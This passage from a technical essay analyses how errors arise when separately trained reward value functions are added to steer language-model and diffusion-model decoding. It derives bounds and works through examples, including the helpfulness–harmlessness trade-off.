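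Their proof goes wrong when it takes a derivative. It starts from the fact used above, that a policy's improvement over the reference policy is the sum of one-step improvements along the text it generates. It then differentiates with respect to the probability of one token at one time step, treating the expectation as if it depended on the policy only at that step. This holds for that step's term, but the token's probability also affects which prefixes appear in the later terms, and the derivative omits those terms. Only the one-step problem remains, so the argument proves the result of Mudgal and colleagues, not the one in the proposition.

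The training procedure shows that the method estimates U. Han and colleagues fit the network to rewards of responses sampled from the frozen model, and check it against the mean reward of ten completions of each half-finished response. Raising the number of training examples from 32,000 to 96,000 reduced the squared error from 0.852 to 0.676 and raised the steered model's reward from 0.287 to 0.411. More accurate estimates help, but they still converge on U.

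Han and colleagues observe that value is linear in reward, so they add separately trained value functions. This is correct for expected values, where the sum gives the same decoder as training one value function on the combined reward. They tested the sum on summarisation, with equal weights on support from the source, coverage of the main ideas, and conciseness. It improved all three. It also beat Rewarded Soup, which averages the parameters of separately fine-tuned models, and a model fine-tuned on the summed reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO's target was nominally the better one, but during training the model swung between the rewards and finally neglected some of them, so the sum did better despite solving a more restricted problem.

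The stronger claim also appears in later work by Hu and colleagues, who present the same rule as the closed-form solution of the whole-response problem. They describe a prefix's value as the expected return over its possible continuations. The better-performing of their training losses only requires the average prediction along a response to match its final reward, so it does not necessarily recover U at each prefix either.

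### Choosing the weights during decoding

Exact addition is especially useful when the weights are unknown. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) presents a method designed to protect whichever reward is doing worst. Each decoding step is a game in which the policy maximises the one-step objective and an adversary chooses the weights to minimise it. The values are again means over reference completions, and networks learn them by regression on final rewards.

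For fixed weights, the policy's best reply is u. Substituting it into the objective leaves a problem in the weights alone: minimise

β log Σ_z π_ref(z|s) exp(Σ_i w_i U_i(sz)/β)

where z is a candidate block of tokens. This function is convex in the weights, so a simple iterative search can find the minimum. The U_i do not depend on the weights, so the decoder computes them once per candidate and reuses them throughout the search. Son and colleagues prove that the resulting weights and policy form a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side can improve alone.

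The equilibrium applies to one decoding step. The weights can change from block to block, so the finished response need not be optimal for any single combined reward. A game over whole responses would instead use one set of weights for the prompt, found by minimising V_w(x). This would require the combined soft value for every set of weights tried.

The method samples 16 blocks of 16 tokens and keeps the one with the highest weighted value. Son and colleagues tested it with a 2-billion-parameter model on helpfulness and harmlessness, with GPT-4o as the judge. They compared each response's lower score with the unsteered response's lower score. Responses steered with adaptive weights won 59.1% of these comparisons, and those steered with fixed equal weights won 57.6%. On another dataset with up to ten objectives, adaptive weights also did better than equal weights, although both did worse as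 the number of objectives grew.

### Exact composition in image generation

The same change of objective appears in image generation. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it over many steps, sampling a slightly cleaner image from a Gaussian distribution at each step. The partly cleaned image corresponds to a prefix, and each denoising step corresponds to a token. The reward applies only to the finished image, so combining separately fine-tuned models step by step raises the same difficulty as in text.

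*Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and Zou, 2026) avoids the difficulty by defining the objective one step at a time. At each partly cleaned image, the policy maximises the gain in expected final reward, assuming that the pre-trained model completes the remaining steps, minus a KL penalty for the current step. This is G again. The partly cleaned images come from a fixed dataset, so current choices cannot influence later ones. The idea comes from trust region policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning method that evaluates a proposed change under an earlier, fixed policy.

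Their main theorem is that the optimum for a combined reward is the weighted product of the single-reward optima at each step. The proof applies the product rule for whole responses to a single step, with U_i(sa) as the reward. Each single-reward optimum is proportional to π_ref(a|s) exp(U_i(sa)/β). Because U is linear in the reward, the weighted exponents add up to U_w(sa)/β, which is the exponent in the step-level optimum for the combined reward.

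For Gaussian steps the product has a simple form. If model i predicts mean μ_i and variance σ_i², the combined step is Gaussian with

1/σ_w² = Σ_i w_i/σ_i² and μ_w = σ_w² Σ_i w_i μ_i/σ_i²

If two equally weighted predictions have means of 0 and 1 and variances of 1 and 4, the combined prediction has a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 1.6. Its mean is closer to that of the prediction with the smaller variance.

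Zhang and colleagues say that their method introduces no approximation error, unlike two earlier ones. The first, DB-MPA, starts from the whole-image optimum, where the correction to each denoising step is the gradient of a soft value. It then adds the corrections for the separate rewards. Zhang and colleagues write out the resulting error term, which compares how far the soft value exceeds the expected value for the combined reward and for the separate rewards. The expected values cancel by linearity, leaving the gradient of the additivity gap, up to sign and a factor of β. The second method, DERADIFF, applies the product rule for finished images at every step.

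Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their sampler is the same as DERADIFF's, so the two methods generate images from the same distribution when given the same fine-tuned models. The sampler reaches the step-level optimum exactly if those models are themselves step-level optima, but it only approximates the whole-image optimum.

The models in the experiments do not clearly meet that last condition. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned them with DPOK, which rewards the finished images that the model generates during training. DPOK's optimum accounts for steering at later steps, so its exponents are soft values. The paper also derives a loss for training step-level optima from pairs of preferred and rejected images, but the experiments do not use it. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the tested combination is exact.

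The tests used Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 25 prompts about coloured objects, such as a purple dog, with 32 images per prompt. The two rewards were ImageReward, which scores how well an image matches the prompt, and VILA, which scores its appearance. The table combines the paper's average scores using the stated weights. CoDe and RGG evaluate the rewards during denoising, and their scores come from an earlier paper.

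| Weight on ImageReward | Unsteered model | Zhang and colleagues | Rewarded Soup | CoDe | RGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.08 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Seconds per image | 5 | 10 | 5 | 185 | 122 |

The step-by-step product has the highest combined score at all three weightings, though at 0.8 its lead is only about 0.01. It takes twice as long as the unsteered model because it runs two models. These results are good for the sampler but don't support the step-level objective, since DERADIFF would have scored the same. The comparison also lacks a model fine-tuned on the weighted reward itself, which would have given some idea of the distance to the whole-image optimum.

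### What the change of target gains and loses

The composition error disappears because the decoder now targets U_w, for which addition is exact. U_w still differs from the combined optimum, and better training of the value functions cannot reduce that difference.

Using expected values instead of soft ones can still be worthwhile. They are easier to estimate, and because they add up, developers can check them: any difference between their sum and a value function trained directly on the combined reward must be training error. Summed expected values also guarantee a result no worse than the reference policy, which summed soft values do not. Suppose two equally weighted rewards are exact opposites, so that every response has the same combined reward and the reference policy is optimal. The expected values sum to a constant, and u leaves the reference policy unchanged. The soft values have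 a higher sum at prefixes where either reward could still turn out high, so the decoder incurs a KL penalty to reach those prefixes and gains no combined reward.

With a single reward, the comparison reverses, because soft values give the exact optimum while expected values can still steer the decoder away from the full proof. The soft sum is therefore exact when all the weight is on one reward, but either sum may be closer to the optimum when the weight is split.

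## How does the error change which token is chosen?

A decoder uses prefix values only to compare candidate tokens, so an error in those values matters only if it differs between candidates. The size of the error at any single prefix is therefore weak evidence of how much harm it does.

### Equal gaps cancel

For a candidate token a, the weighted sum of soft values is V_w(sa) + Δ(sa), where Δ is the additivity gap. Putting this into the decoding rule gives the decoder's next-token distribution in terms of the optimum's:

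q(a|s) = π_w*(a|s) exp(Δ(sa)/β) / N(s)

N(s) = Σ_a π_w*(a|s) exp(Δ(sa)/β)

If the gap is the same number c for every candidate, then exp(c/β) appears in both the numerator and N(s) and cancels, so q equals π_w*. If the gaps differ, the odds between two tokens change by a factor that depends only on the difference:

q(a|s) / q(b|s) = [π_w*(a|s) / π_w*(b|s)] × exp((Δ(sa) − Δ(sb))/β)

A difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 1.5 at β = 0.25 and by 7.4 at β = 0.05.

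### A bound for one token

Let R(s) be the range of the gap at prefix s, meaning the largest Δ(sa) minus the smallest. The range limits how far the decoder's next-token distribution can be from the optimum's:

KL(π_w*(·|s) ‖ q(·|s)) ≤ R(s)²/(8β²)

*Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) proves this for any error in the scores that a model turns into token probabilities. The proof moves gradually from one distribution to the other. Let p_t(a) be proportional to π_w*(a|s) exp(tΔ(sa)/β), so that p_0 is the optimum and p_1 is the decoder, and define

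g(t) = log Σ_a π_w*(a|s) exp(tΔ(sa)/β)

Then g(0) = 0, the slope g′(0) is the mean of Δ/β under the optimum, and the second derivative g″(t) is the variance of Δ/β under p_t. From the formula for q, the divergence is g(1) − g′(0), which is what remains of g(1) after removing its linear part. Taylor's theorem writes that remainder as an integral:

KL(π_w* ‖ q) = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) Var_{p_t}(Δ/β) dt

A quantity confined to an interval of width R/β has a variance of at most R²/(4β²), which it reaches when it takes each endpoint half the time. Multiplying this by the integral of 1 − t from 0 to 1, which is 1/2, gives the bound R²/(8β²). Swapping the two distributions doesn't change the range, so the same bound holds for KL(q ‖ π_w*).

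The argument works for any two exponential reweightings of the same base distribution, as *Online discrete optimization in social networks in the presence of Knightian uncertainty* (2013) showed in another setting. It therefore also applies to the expected-value decoder, with the range of V_w − U_w replacing the range of Δ.

The square makes the bound loose when the range is large compared with β. *How Wrong Can a Good Predictor Be?* (2026) proves that the divergence is also at most R/β, which is the smaller limit when R exceeds 8β. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the gap does too, and this second limit helps only when β is below 0.125.

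Neither limit depends on how likely the tokens are. A gap of 0.5 on a token that would never be picked under either distribution raises R and changes nothing else. Some decoders evaluate only some of the tokens. The one by Carleton and colleagues evaluates only the most likely tokens under the reference policy, so only gaps among those tokens can affect its choice.

### From one token to the whole response

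The first section showed that any decoder falls short of the best objective by β times its divergence from the combined optimum, taken over whole responses. To connect this with single tokens, compare what a policy π achieves from prefix s with the best achievable:

V_w(s) − J_w(π; s) = β KL(π(·|s) ‖ π_w*(·|s)) + E_{a∼π}[V_w(sa) − J_w(π; sa)]

The shortfall at a prefix is the cost of the next token's distribution plus the average shortfall afterwards. It is zero for a finished response, so repeating the step to the end gives

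J(π_w*) − J(π) = β E_π[Σ_t KL(π(·|s_t) ‖ π_w*(·|s_t))]

*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) proves this identity for sequential problems in general, including those where actions have random results. The average is over text the decoder generates, so a bad distribution at a prefix the decoder never reaches does not affect it.

Combining the identity with the one-token bound, the loss from adding soft values is at most

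E_q[Σ_t R(s_t)²] / (8β)

In the earlier 200-token example, where every candidate has the same gap, this limit is zero, which is the true loss.

### Three first tokens

The following example has two equally weighted rewards and β = 0.25. The reference policy chooses among three first tokens with equal probability, and a second token then completes the response:

- After A, the rewards are (1, 0) or (0, 1), with equal chance.
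- After B, they are always (0.6, 0.6).
- After C, they are (1, 1) or (0, 0), with equal chance.

Token A leads to a response that is either helpful or harmless, but never both. Token B leads to a compromise between the two, and token C leads to a response that is either both helpful and harmless or neither.

After A, the combined reward is 0.5 whichever ending follows, so V_w is 0.5. But each reward alone is 1 or 0 with equal chance, so V_1 and V_2 are both 0.25 × log(0.5 e⁴ + 0.5) = 0.831. After C, the combined reward is 1 or 0 with equal chance, so V_w is also 0.831.

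| First token | Combined soft value V_w | Sum of expected values | Sum of soft values | Additivity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.831 | 0.331 |
| B | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0 |
| C | 0.831 | 0.500 | 0.831 | 0 |

The optimal decoder computes its probabilities by exponentiating each V_w/β, which gives 7.39, 11.02 and 27.80, and dividing each result by the total, 46.21. The other two decoders do the same with their own columns.

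All three decoders choose the second token the same way, because every kind of value equals the reward once the response is finished. After A they pick each ending half the time, and after C they pick the good ending 98% of the time. The differences in the next table therefore come entirely from the first token.

| | Optimum | Expected values | Soft values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.160 | 0.286 | 0.417 |
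| Probability of B | 0.239 | 0.427 | 0.165 |
| Probability of C | 0.602 | 0.286 | 0.417 |
| Mean combined reward | 0.814 | 0.681 | 0.718 |
| KL penalty | 0.130 | 0.048 | 0.081 |
| Objective | 0.684 | 0.633 | 0.637 |
| Loss | 0 | 0.051 | 0.047 |

Some probabilities do not add to exactly 1 because of rounding. The unsteered model has an objective value of 0.533, so steering with each sum achieves about two thirds of the available improvement.

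The decoders have similar losses but go wrong at different tokens. Adding soft values gives A as high a score as C. A's helpfulness value is based on the helpful ending and its harmlessness value on the harmless one, but no response contains both endings. As a result, A goes from the least likely token to one of the two most likely, and B, the compromise, becomes the least likely.

Adding expected values gives A and B their correct values but gives C 0.5 because it ignores later steering, as with the full proof in the previous section. The decoder therefore chooses C less than half as often as is optimal.

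The two errors happen to be the same size. The soft sum is 0.331 too high at A, and the expected sum is 0.331 too low at C, so the one-token bound gives both decoders the same limit: a divergence of 0.219, or a loss of 0.055. Cesar and Rogers (2020), in *Bounding, Concentrating, and Truncating*, use a slightly tighter limit from differential privacy, a field that measures how much a randomised output reveals about one person's data. With ρ = R/β, it is

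ρ/(e^ρ − 1) − 1 − log(ρ/(e^ρ − 1))

which here equals 0.214, for a loss of 0.054. The actual losses are not far below, so the example is near the worst that an error of this range can do at a single token.

### Why better value functions would not separate A from C

V_1 and V_2 are both 0.831 at A and at C, so no formula that takes only these two numbers can rank C above A. Including the expected values U_1 and U_2 would not help, since both are 0.5 at each token. Even the full distribution of each reward is the same after A as after C, with a score of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The tokens differ only in which scores occur together, and value functions trained on one reward at a time do not capture that.

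A decoder that always takes the highest-scoring token would therefore have a tie between A and C under the soft sum. With trained networks, small errors in the value estimates would determine which one it chooses, even though C is worth 0.331 more than A.

The example also shows a problem with the retraining that Carleton and colleagues use to move expected values towards soft ones. If the retraining worked fully, it would correct the value of C from 0.5 to 0.831, and it would also raise the sum at A by the same amount, even though 0.5 was already correct there.

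Hunt and colleagues built control tasks with the same conflict, which they call "tricky" tasks. In one, a point mass starts in the middle of a square with three reward regions, worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75). With equal weights, the third region is best because it gives a combined reward of 0.75, while the others give 0.5 each. But both single-reward policies tend to move left and down, so adding their values favours those directions too, and the point mass does not reach the third region. Adding the values performed poorly even though the task used no language model or learned reward.

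### Disagreement one token later

The Rényi identity gives the gap at A by a second route. After A, the helpfulness optimum chooses the ending (1, 0) with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + 1) = 0.982 and the ending (0, 1) with probability 0.018. The harmlessness optimum has these the other way round. Their overlap is

2 × √(0.982 × 0.018) = 0.266

and the gap is −0.25 × log 0.266 = 0.331, as in the table. After B there is only one pair of rewards, and after C both optima favour the same ending equally strongly, so the overlap is 1 and the gap is zero.

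At the first token, however, the two optima are identical. Each chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.417, 0.165 and 0.417, because V_1 and V_2 are equal at every candidate. Multiplying the square roots of each token's two probabilities and rescaling gives the soft-sum decoder's distribution, which is therefore the same as well. The decoder makes its only mistake at this token, but a developer who compared two specialised models here would find no conflict. The conflict appears at the second token, after A has been chosen and the decoder can no longer avoid it.

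Haarnoja and colleagues offer the intuition that composition works better when the policies agree on an action or are indifferent to each other's actions. Agreement on the current action is not enough, and their formal bound also includes disagreement at later steps.

The loss formula from the section on soft values gives the same figure. The only next-token disagreement is at A, where it contributes 0.331. The decoder reaches A 41.7% of the time, so the average contribution is 0.138. Subtracting the gap at the prompt, 0.091, leaves 0.047.

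### How the ranking depends on β

Suppose the reference policy now chooses only between A and B, with equal probability. The combined reward is 0.5 after A and 0.6 after B whatever happens next, so the optimal policy gives B the higher probability at every β. The sum of soft values at B is always 0.6, but at A it is β log((1 + e^(1/β))/2), which rises towards 1 as β falls.

| β | Sum of soft values at A | Probability of A, soft values | Probability of A, optimum |
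|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.931 | 0.965 | 0.269 |
| 0.25 | 0.831 | 0.716 | 0.401 |
| 0.5 | 0.717 | 0.558 | 0.450 |
| 1 | 0.620 | 0.505 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.562 | 0.495 | 0.488 |

The sum ranks A above B until β reaches about 1.22, where steering is so weak that even the optimum chooses B only 52% of the time. In this example, the sum therefore favors the wrong token whenever steering is strong enough to have much effect.

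At β = 0.25, steering with the added soft values gives a lower objective than not steering. The unsteered model has a mean combined reward of 0.55 and no KL penalty, so its objective is 0.55. Steering this way lowers the mean reward to 0.528 and adds a penalty of 0.024, so the objective falls to 0.504. Steering with the expected values instead reaches the optimal objective of 0.555, because V_w equals U_w at both tokens.

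At β = 0.25, B would be better than A but rank below it with any score between 0.5 and 0.831 on both rewards, not just 0.6. As β approaches zero, the upper limit of this range approaches 1.

When B and C are the only choices, the soft sum is exact and the expected values are wrong. The expected values always rank B first, at 0.6 against 0.5 for C. C ranks first under the optimum when V_w(C) is above 0.6. V_w(C) follows the same formula as the soft sum at A, so this happens when β is below the same threshold of about 1.22. At β = 0.25, the expected-value decoder reaches an objective of 0.688, which is better than the unsteered model's 0.55 but below the optimum of 0.741.

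When all three tokens are available, strong steering separates the two methods further. As β approaches zero, the expected-value decoder always chooses B and scores 0.6. The soft-sum decoder chooses A and C equally often and scores 0.75 on average, while the optimum always chooses C and scores 1. At β = 1, each sum loses only about 0.0016. The soft sum's advantage at small β depends on C being available. Without C, it would always choose A and score 0.5, while the expected-value decoder would still score 0.6.

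## How large is the error, and when is adding values good enough?

In the three-token example, each sum loses about 0.05 at β = 0.25 but only 0.0016 at β = 1. Expanding the soft value in powers of 1/β explains why weaker steering reduces the loss so much, and gives an estimate of the gap that a developer can compute from sampled completions. The formulas below follow from the definitions unless a source is named.

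### Mean, variance and higher terms

The logarithm of an average exponential has a standard expansion, which for a soft value reads

V_i(s) = U_i(s) + Var(r_i | s)/(2β) + κ_3(r_i | s)/(6β²) + …

The first term is the expected value, and the second grows with the spread of the scores. In the third term, κ_3 is the average cubed deviation from the mean, which measures how lopsided the scores are.

The means add exactly, so the additivity gap starts with the variances:

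Δ(s) ≈ [Σ_i w_i Var(r_i | s) − Var(r_w | s)]/(2β)

This simplifies. For a single completion, let x_i be the amount by which r_i exceeds its mean. If the weights sum to 1, then

Σ_i w_i x_i² − (Σ_i w_i x_i)² = Σ_{i<j} w_i w_j (x_i − x_j)²

and averaging over completions gives

Δ(s) ≈ Σ_{i<j} w_i w_j Var(r_i − r_j | s)/(2β)

To this order, each pair of rewards contributes to the gap according to how much the difference between their scores varies. If the rewards are jointly Gaussian given the prefix, every term after the variance is zero and the formula is exact at any β.

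Adding values gives log-odds that are correct to first order in 1/β. The decoder exponentiates V/β, in which the mean contributes a term of order 1/β and the variance a term of order 1/β². Both sums have the correct mean, so their log-odds errors are of order 1/β². The loss is β times a divergence, and a small divergence is proportional to the square of the log-odds error, so for large β the loss shrinks as 1/β³. In the three-token example, doubling β from 1 to 2 cuts the loss of either sum from 0.0016 to 0.0002.

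The approximation fails when steering is strong. For the three responses A, B and C of the earlier sections, with equal weights:

| β | Exact gap | Variance formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.039 | 0.042 |
| 1 | 0.073 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.167 |
| 0.25 | 0.178 | 0.333 |
| 0.1 | 0.203 | 0.833 |

Including more terms does not reliably improve the estimate. At β = 0.25, the third-order term lowers it to 0.200, but the fourth-order term then lowers it to 0.062.

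### Which sum is closer to the combined value?

The expected values fall short of V_w by about Var(r_w | s)/(2β). For two rewards with equal weights, equal variances σ² and correlation ρ over the completions of s, the two errors are

- soft sum: too high by about σ²(1 − ρ)/(4β);
- expected sum: too low by about σ²(1 + ρ)/(4β).

The soft sum is therefore closer when the rewards tend to rise together, and the expected sum is closer when one tends to fall as the other rises. With equal weights, the sign of the correlation determines which sum is closer, even if the variances differ. In the three-response example, ρ is −0.79 and the expected sum is closer, with an error of 0.043 compared with 0.178 for the soft sum.

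The soft sum does better when the weights are unequal, and it is exact when one reward has all the weight. If the variances are equal and the first reward has weight w, the soft sum is closer whenever the correlation ρ exceeds 1 − 1/(4w(1−w)), which is −0.56 at w = 0.8. Once either weight passes about 0.85, the soft sum is closer at every correlation. The soft sum does worse as more rewards are added. For m independent rewards with equal weights and variances, its error is m − 1 times the expected sum's, so with ten rewards it is nine times as large.

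Only differences in value between candidate tokens affect the decoder, so an estimate with smaller errors can still lead to worse token choices. Suppose two tokens are equally likely under the reference policy and have the same mean combined reward. The rewards are Gaussian, the weights are equal and β = 0.25. After either token, r_1 − r_2 has a variance of 0.4. The combined reward has a variance of 0.05 after the first token and does not vary after the second. The optimal odds are then 1.49 to 1 in favor of the first token. The soft sum is 0.2 too high at both tokens, so its errors cancel and it gives exactly those odds. The expected sum is 0.1 too low at the first token and exact at the second. Its error is smaller at each token, but it rates them equally because their mean rewards are the same.

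When the errors are small, the loss at one token is about the variance of the errors across candidates, divided by 2β. For the soft sum, this loss therefore comes from differences in how much conflict the candidates leave unresolved.

### Bounds that hold at any β

For two rewards, one can plot the combined soft value at a fixed prefix against the weight w on the first reward. The curve runs from V_2 at w = 0 to V_1 at w = 1. Adding soft values replaces it with the straight line between those endpoints, and the gap is the distance by which the curve sags below the line. Differentiating V_w gives the slope and the curvature:

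dV_w/dw = E[r_1 − r_2] and d²V_w/dw² = Var(r_1 − r_2)/β

with both averages taken under π_w*, the optimum for weight w, over completions of s. The variance formula amounts to using the reference policy's variance for the whole curve. In the three-response example at β = 0.25, that variance is 0.67, but it is only 0.38 under the equally weighted optimum and 0.25 under either single-reward optimum. This is why the formula overestimates the gap there.

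A convex curve lies above its tangents. Applying this at the two ends gives a limit that does not contain β:

Δ(s) ≤ w(1−w) × (E_{π_1*}[r_1 − r_2 | s] − E_{π_2*}[r_1 − r_2 | s])

If the curvature is constant, as it is for Gaussian rewards, the gap is exactly half this limit. In the example, half the limit of 0.334 is 0.167, close to the true gap of 0.178. A developer can compute the limit at the prompt using only the mean scores of the two single-reward policies.

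Ranges give another bound. A quantity confined to an interval of width R has a variance of at most R²/4 under any policy. If R_D is the range of r_1 − r_2 over the completions that the reference policy could write, then

Δ(s) ≤ w(1−w) R_D²/(8β)

If the developer knows only the range R_i of each reward, the same argument shows that V_i exceeds U_i by at most R_i²/(8β). Since V_w is never below U_w, any number of rewards satisfies

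Δ(s) ≤ Σ_i w_i R_i²/(8β)

For two rewards, the bound from R_D is always at least as tight as the other bound. This is because R_D is at most R_1 + R_2, and w R_1² + (1−w) R_2² minus w(1−w)(R_1 + R_2)² equals (w R_1 − (1−w) R_2)², which is never negative.

For rewards between 0 and 1, both bounds are at most 1/(8β). At β = 1 this is 0.125, close to the gap of 0.120 after token A in the three-token example. At β = 0.25 the bound is 0.5 and the gap is 0.331.

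These limits give a sufficient condition for adding soft values. With equal weights, if r_1 − r_2 varies by no more than about 1.8β over all completions, the gap at every prefix lies between 0 and 0.1β. The decoder's odds between any two tokens are then within a factor of about 1.1 of the optimal odds. By the loss bound from the previous section, a 200-token response loses at most 0.25β.

### Very strong steering

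As β approaches zero, each soft value approaches the best score that any possible completion reaches. The gap therefore approaches

Σ_i w_i max_y r_i(y) − max_y r_w(y)

where y runs over completions that the reference policy could write. In the three-response example this is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and after token A it is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The limit is zero when one completion is the best on every reward with positive weight.

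How small β must be depends on how rare the best completions are. If their total probability is p, the soft value is below the best score by at most β log(1/p). A response that needs particular wording may have a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, which makes this bound 100β. The small-β limit may therefore describe text generation poorly even when β is small compared with the rewards.

The gap can also be largest at intermediate β. Suppose 2% of completions score 1 on both rewards, and the rest score 1 on just one, split evenly between the two rewards, and 0 on the other. With equal weights, the gap is 0.12 at β = 1, 0.31 at β = 0.25, 0.30 at β = 0.1 and 0.03 at β = 0.01. At β = 0.1, nearly all of each separate value comes from the common completions that satisfy one reward, whereas a high combined reward requires the rare ones that satisfy both. At β = 0.01, the steering is strong enough to select those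 rare completions, so the gap almost disappears.

Haarnoja and colleagues tested adding values on a task with compatible goals. A simulated arm learned to push a cylinder to a given horizontal position, and separately to a given vertical position. They then added the two sets of values to move the cylinder to the point that satisfies both goals. One of their algorithms, DDPG, learns deterministic policies, which correspond to β = 0, so their bounds do not apply to it. With DDPG, adding values left the cylinder 0.09 to 0.19 from three targets, compared with 0.14 to 0.24 for policies trained on the targets directly. Adding learned values can still fail when the goals are compatible. With another algorithm, NAF, it left the cylinder 0.43 from one target, compared with 0.15 after direct training.

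### Cases in which composition is exact

Once a response is finished, each value equals its reward, so both sums are exact. Urain and colleagues similarly observe that in robot control, when one action is left, the average of the separate optimal values is the optimal value for the averaged reward. Working backwards from that point, they derive a recursion for the error over longer horizons.

Adding values can make a language model end its response too early or too late. A model usually stops by generating a special end token. At any prefix, the sums are exact for that token but not, in general, for tokens that continue the response. The soft sum can only overrate continuations, so it never gives the end token a higher probability than the optimum does, and usually gives it a lower one. The expected sum can only underrate continuations, so it errs towards stopping. For example, suppose the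 optimum stops with probability 0.5 at β = 0.25. This probability falls to 0.31 if the soft sum is 0.2 too high for every continuation, and rises to 0.69 if the expected sum is 0.2 too low for every continuation.

By Hölder's inequality, the gap at a prefix is zero if r_1 − r_2 is the same for every completion of that prefix.

**Independent rewards, each with weight 1.** The attribute example showed that these soft values add exactly. If the rewards are not independent, the sum of the soft values exceeds the correct value by about

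−Σ_{i<j} Cov(r_i, r_j | s)/β

Some rewards may be nearly independent in practice. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), which trains one model to follow many weight settings, finds that its reward models for summary quality and for faithfulness to the source score responses nearly independently, and concludes that there is little trade-off between the two to trace. But if the rewards are also nearly independent among completions of one prefix, an equally weighted average of their soft values is still too high, by about σ²/(4β) when both rewards have variance σ².

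Separate soft values combine without error when the combined reward is a soft maximum, which rewards reaching either goal. *Compositionality of optimal control laws* (Todorov, 2009) proves this for problems that differ only in the cost of the final state. The paper defines desirability as the exponential of the negative optimal cost, which is exp(V/β) in the present notation. Desirability satisfies a linear equation, so if the final desirability of a new problem is a weighted sum of the old ones, the same weighted sum holds at every earlier state.

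Urain and colleagues describe Todorov's result as covering the sum of the rewards, but his condition requires the soft maximum.

The resulting policy is a mixture of the single-reward optima, not a product:

π*(a|s) = Σ_i m_i(s) π_i*(a|s), with m_i(s) proportional to w_i exp(V_i(s)/β)

As the text develops, the mixture shifts towards the reward that the prefix suits better. In the three-response example at β = 0.25, it gives A and B probabilities of 0.35 each and C 0.31, whereas the optimum for the weighted average gives C 0.62. The mixture is the exact optimum for a different objective, under which a response with one excellent score ranks above a good compromise.

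van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2019), in *Composing Value Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, prove the rule for rewards with a KL penalty towards a reference policy, the objective used here. They assume that the tasks differ only in their final rewards and that actions have certain results. Text generation meets both conditions. As β approaches zero, the weights lose their influence and the combined value becomes the largest of the separate values. In a video game, for instance, this rule combines a network that learned to collect purple objects with one that learned to collect blue ones.

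Their counterexample shows why certainty matters. One action reaches the purple goal with probability 0.8 and the blue goal with probability 0.1, and a second action reverses these probabilities. A third always satisfies "purple or blue" because it reaches one goal or the other, each with probability 0.5. Scoring each action by the larger of its two separate values gives the first two actions 0.8 and the third 0.5, so the rule picks one of the first two, which fails one time in ten.

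### Position and reward scale in text generation

The amount of unresolved conflict tends to fall as the response grows. For two rewards and a next token a drawn from the reference policy,

Var(r_1 − r_2 | s) = E_a[Var(r_1 − r_2 | sa)] + Var_a(E[r_1 − r_2 | sa])

Both terms are non-negative, so the average variance after the next token cannot exceed the variance before it. Urain and colleagues similarly conclude that the error grows with the number of steps remaining, and expect composition to perform worse on tasks that need long-range planning. This holds on average but not along every path. In the three-token example at β = 0.25, the gap of 0.091 at the prompt rises to 0.331 after A but falls to zero after B or C.

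*Which Preferences to Train On?* includes responses that illustrate this. Asked which animals a person can hunt for fun, the trained model lists animals when all the weight is on helpfulness and refuses when it is all on harmlessness. With equal weights, it lists animals and adds advice about licences and local laws. Early in the reply, the model can still either refuse or answer. A complete refusal probably determines most of both scores, while the start of an answer can still lead to careful or careless advice. If so, the gap is larger for the answer, and the soft sum overestimates the answer's value relative to the refusal's.

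The optimum and both decoders depend only on the ratio of reward to β, so multiplying every reward and β by the same number leaves them unchanged. Tripling the rewards alone multiplies the second-order gap by nine, and tripling a single reward can make that reward dominate the gap. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in a training method that divides the total reward by its standard deviation over several responses to the same prompt. In the paper's constructed example, two rewards have a correlation of 0.98 and variances of about 0.175, while a third has a variance of 14.2 and alone accounts for 91% of the variance of the total. With equal weights in the gap formula, the pairs that include the third reward produce over 99.9% of the gap.

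The scores collected in such training are close to those used in the variance formula at the prompt, but they match exactly only while the model being trained is still the reference policy.

### How strongly do helpfulness and harmlessness conflict?

In the formula, ρ is the correlation between the two rewards across the reference policy's completions of a single prefix. Published figures often describe something else. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that safety and helpfulness were negatively correlated across training configurations, with an R² of 0.77, which implies a correlation of −0.88. In *GD²PO* (2026), by contrast, scores for usefulness and harmlessness tend to improve together. Both results describe how training changes average scores, so neither gives ρ. A model can improve on both rewards while its individual responses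 to a prompt still trade one off against the other.

Comparisons between two responses to the same prompt are more relevant. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, train separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness and test them on pairs in which one response is known to be better. On the harder AlpacaEval pairs, which test general instruction following, the helpfulness models score the better response higher 95.6% of the time and the harmlessness models 15.9%. The two kinds of model must therefore disagree on at least 79.7% of the pairs.

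An agreement rate converts roughly to a correlation if we assume the scores are jointly Gaussian and the two responses are independent draws. Two scores with correlation ρ then rank a pair of responses the same way with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, so agreement on at most 20.3% of pairs implies a correlation of −0.80 or lower. With equal weights and variances, the soft sum's value error would be at least nine times the expected sum's.

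This is an illustration, not an estimate for a particular assistant. The benchmark selects its pairs instead of drawing them from one reference policy, and the reward models are small, built on GPT-2 and SmolLM2. The degree of conflict also depends on the prompts. On one set of adversarial instructions, the harmlessness models are right 74.3% of the time and the helpfulness models 23.5%. The same conversion then gives only an upper limit of about −0.02, so anything from near-independence to strong conflict is possible.

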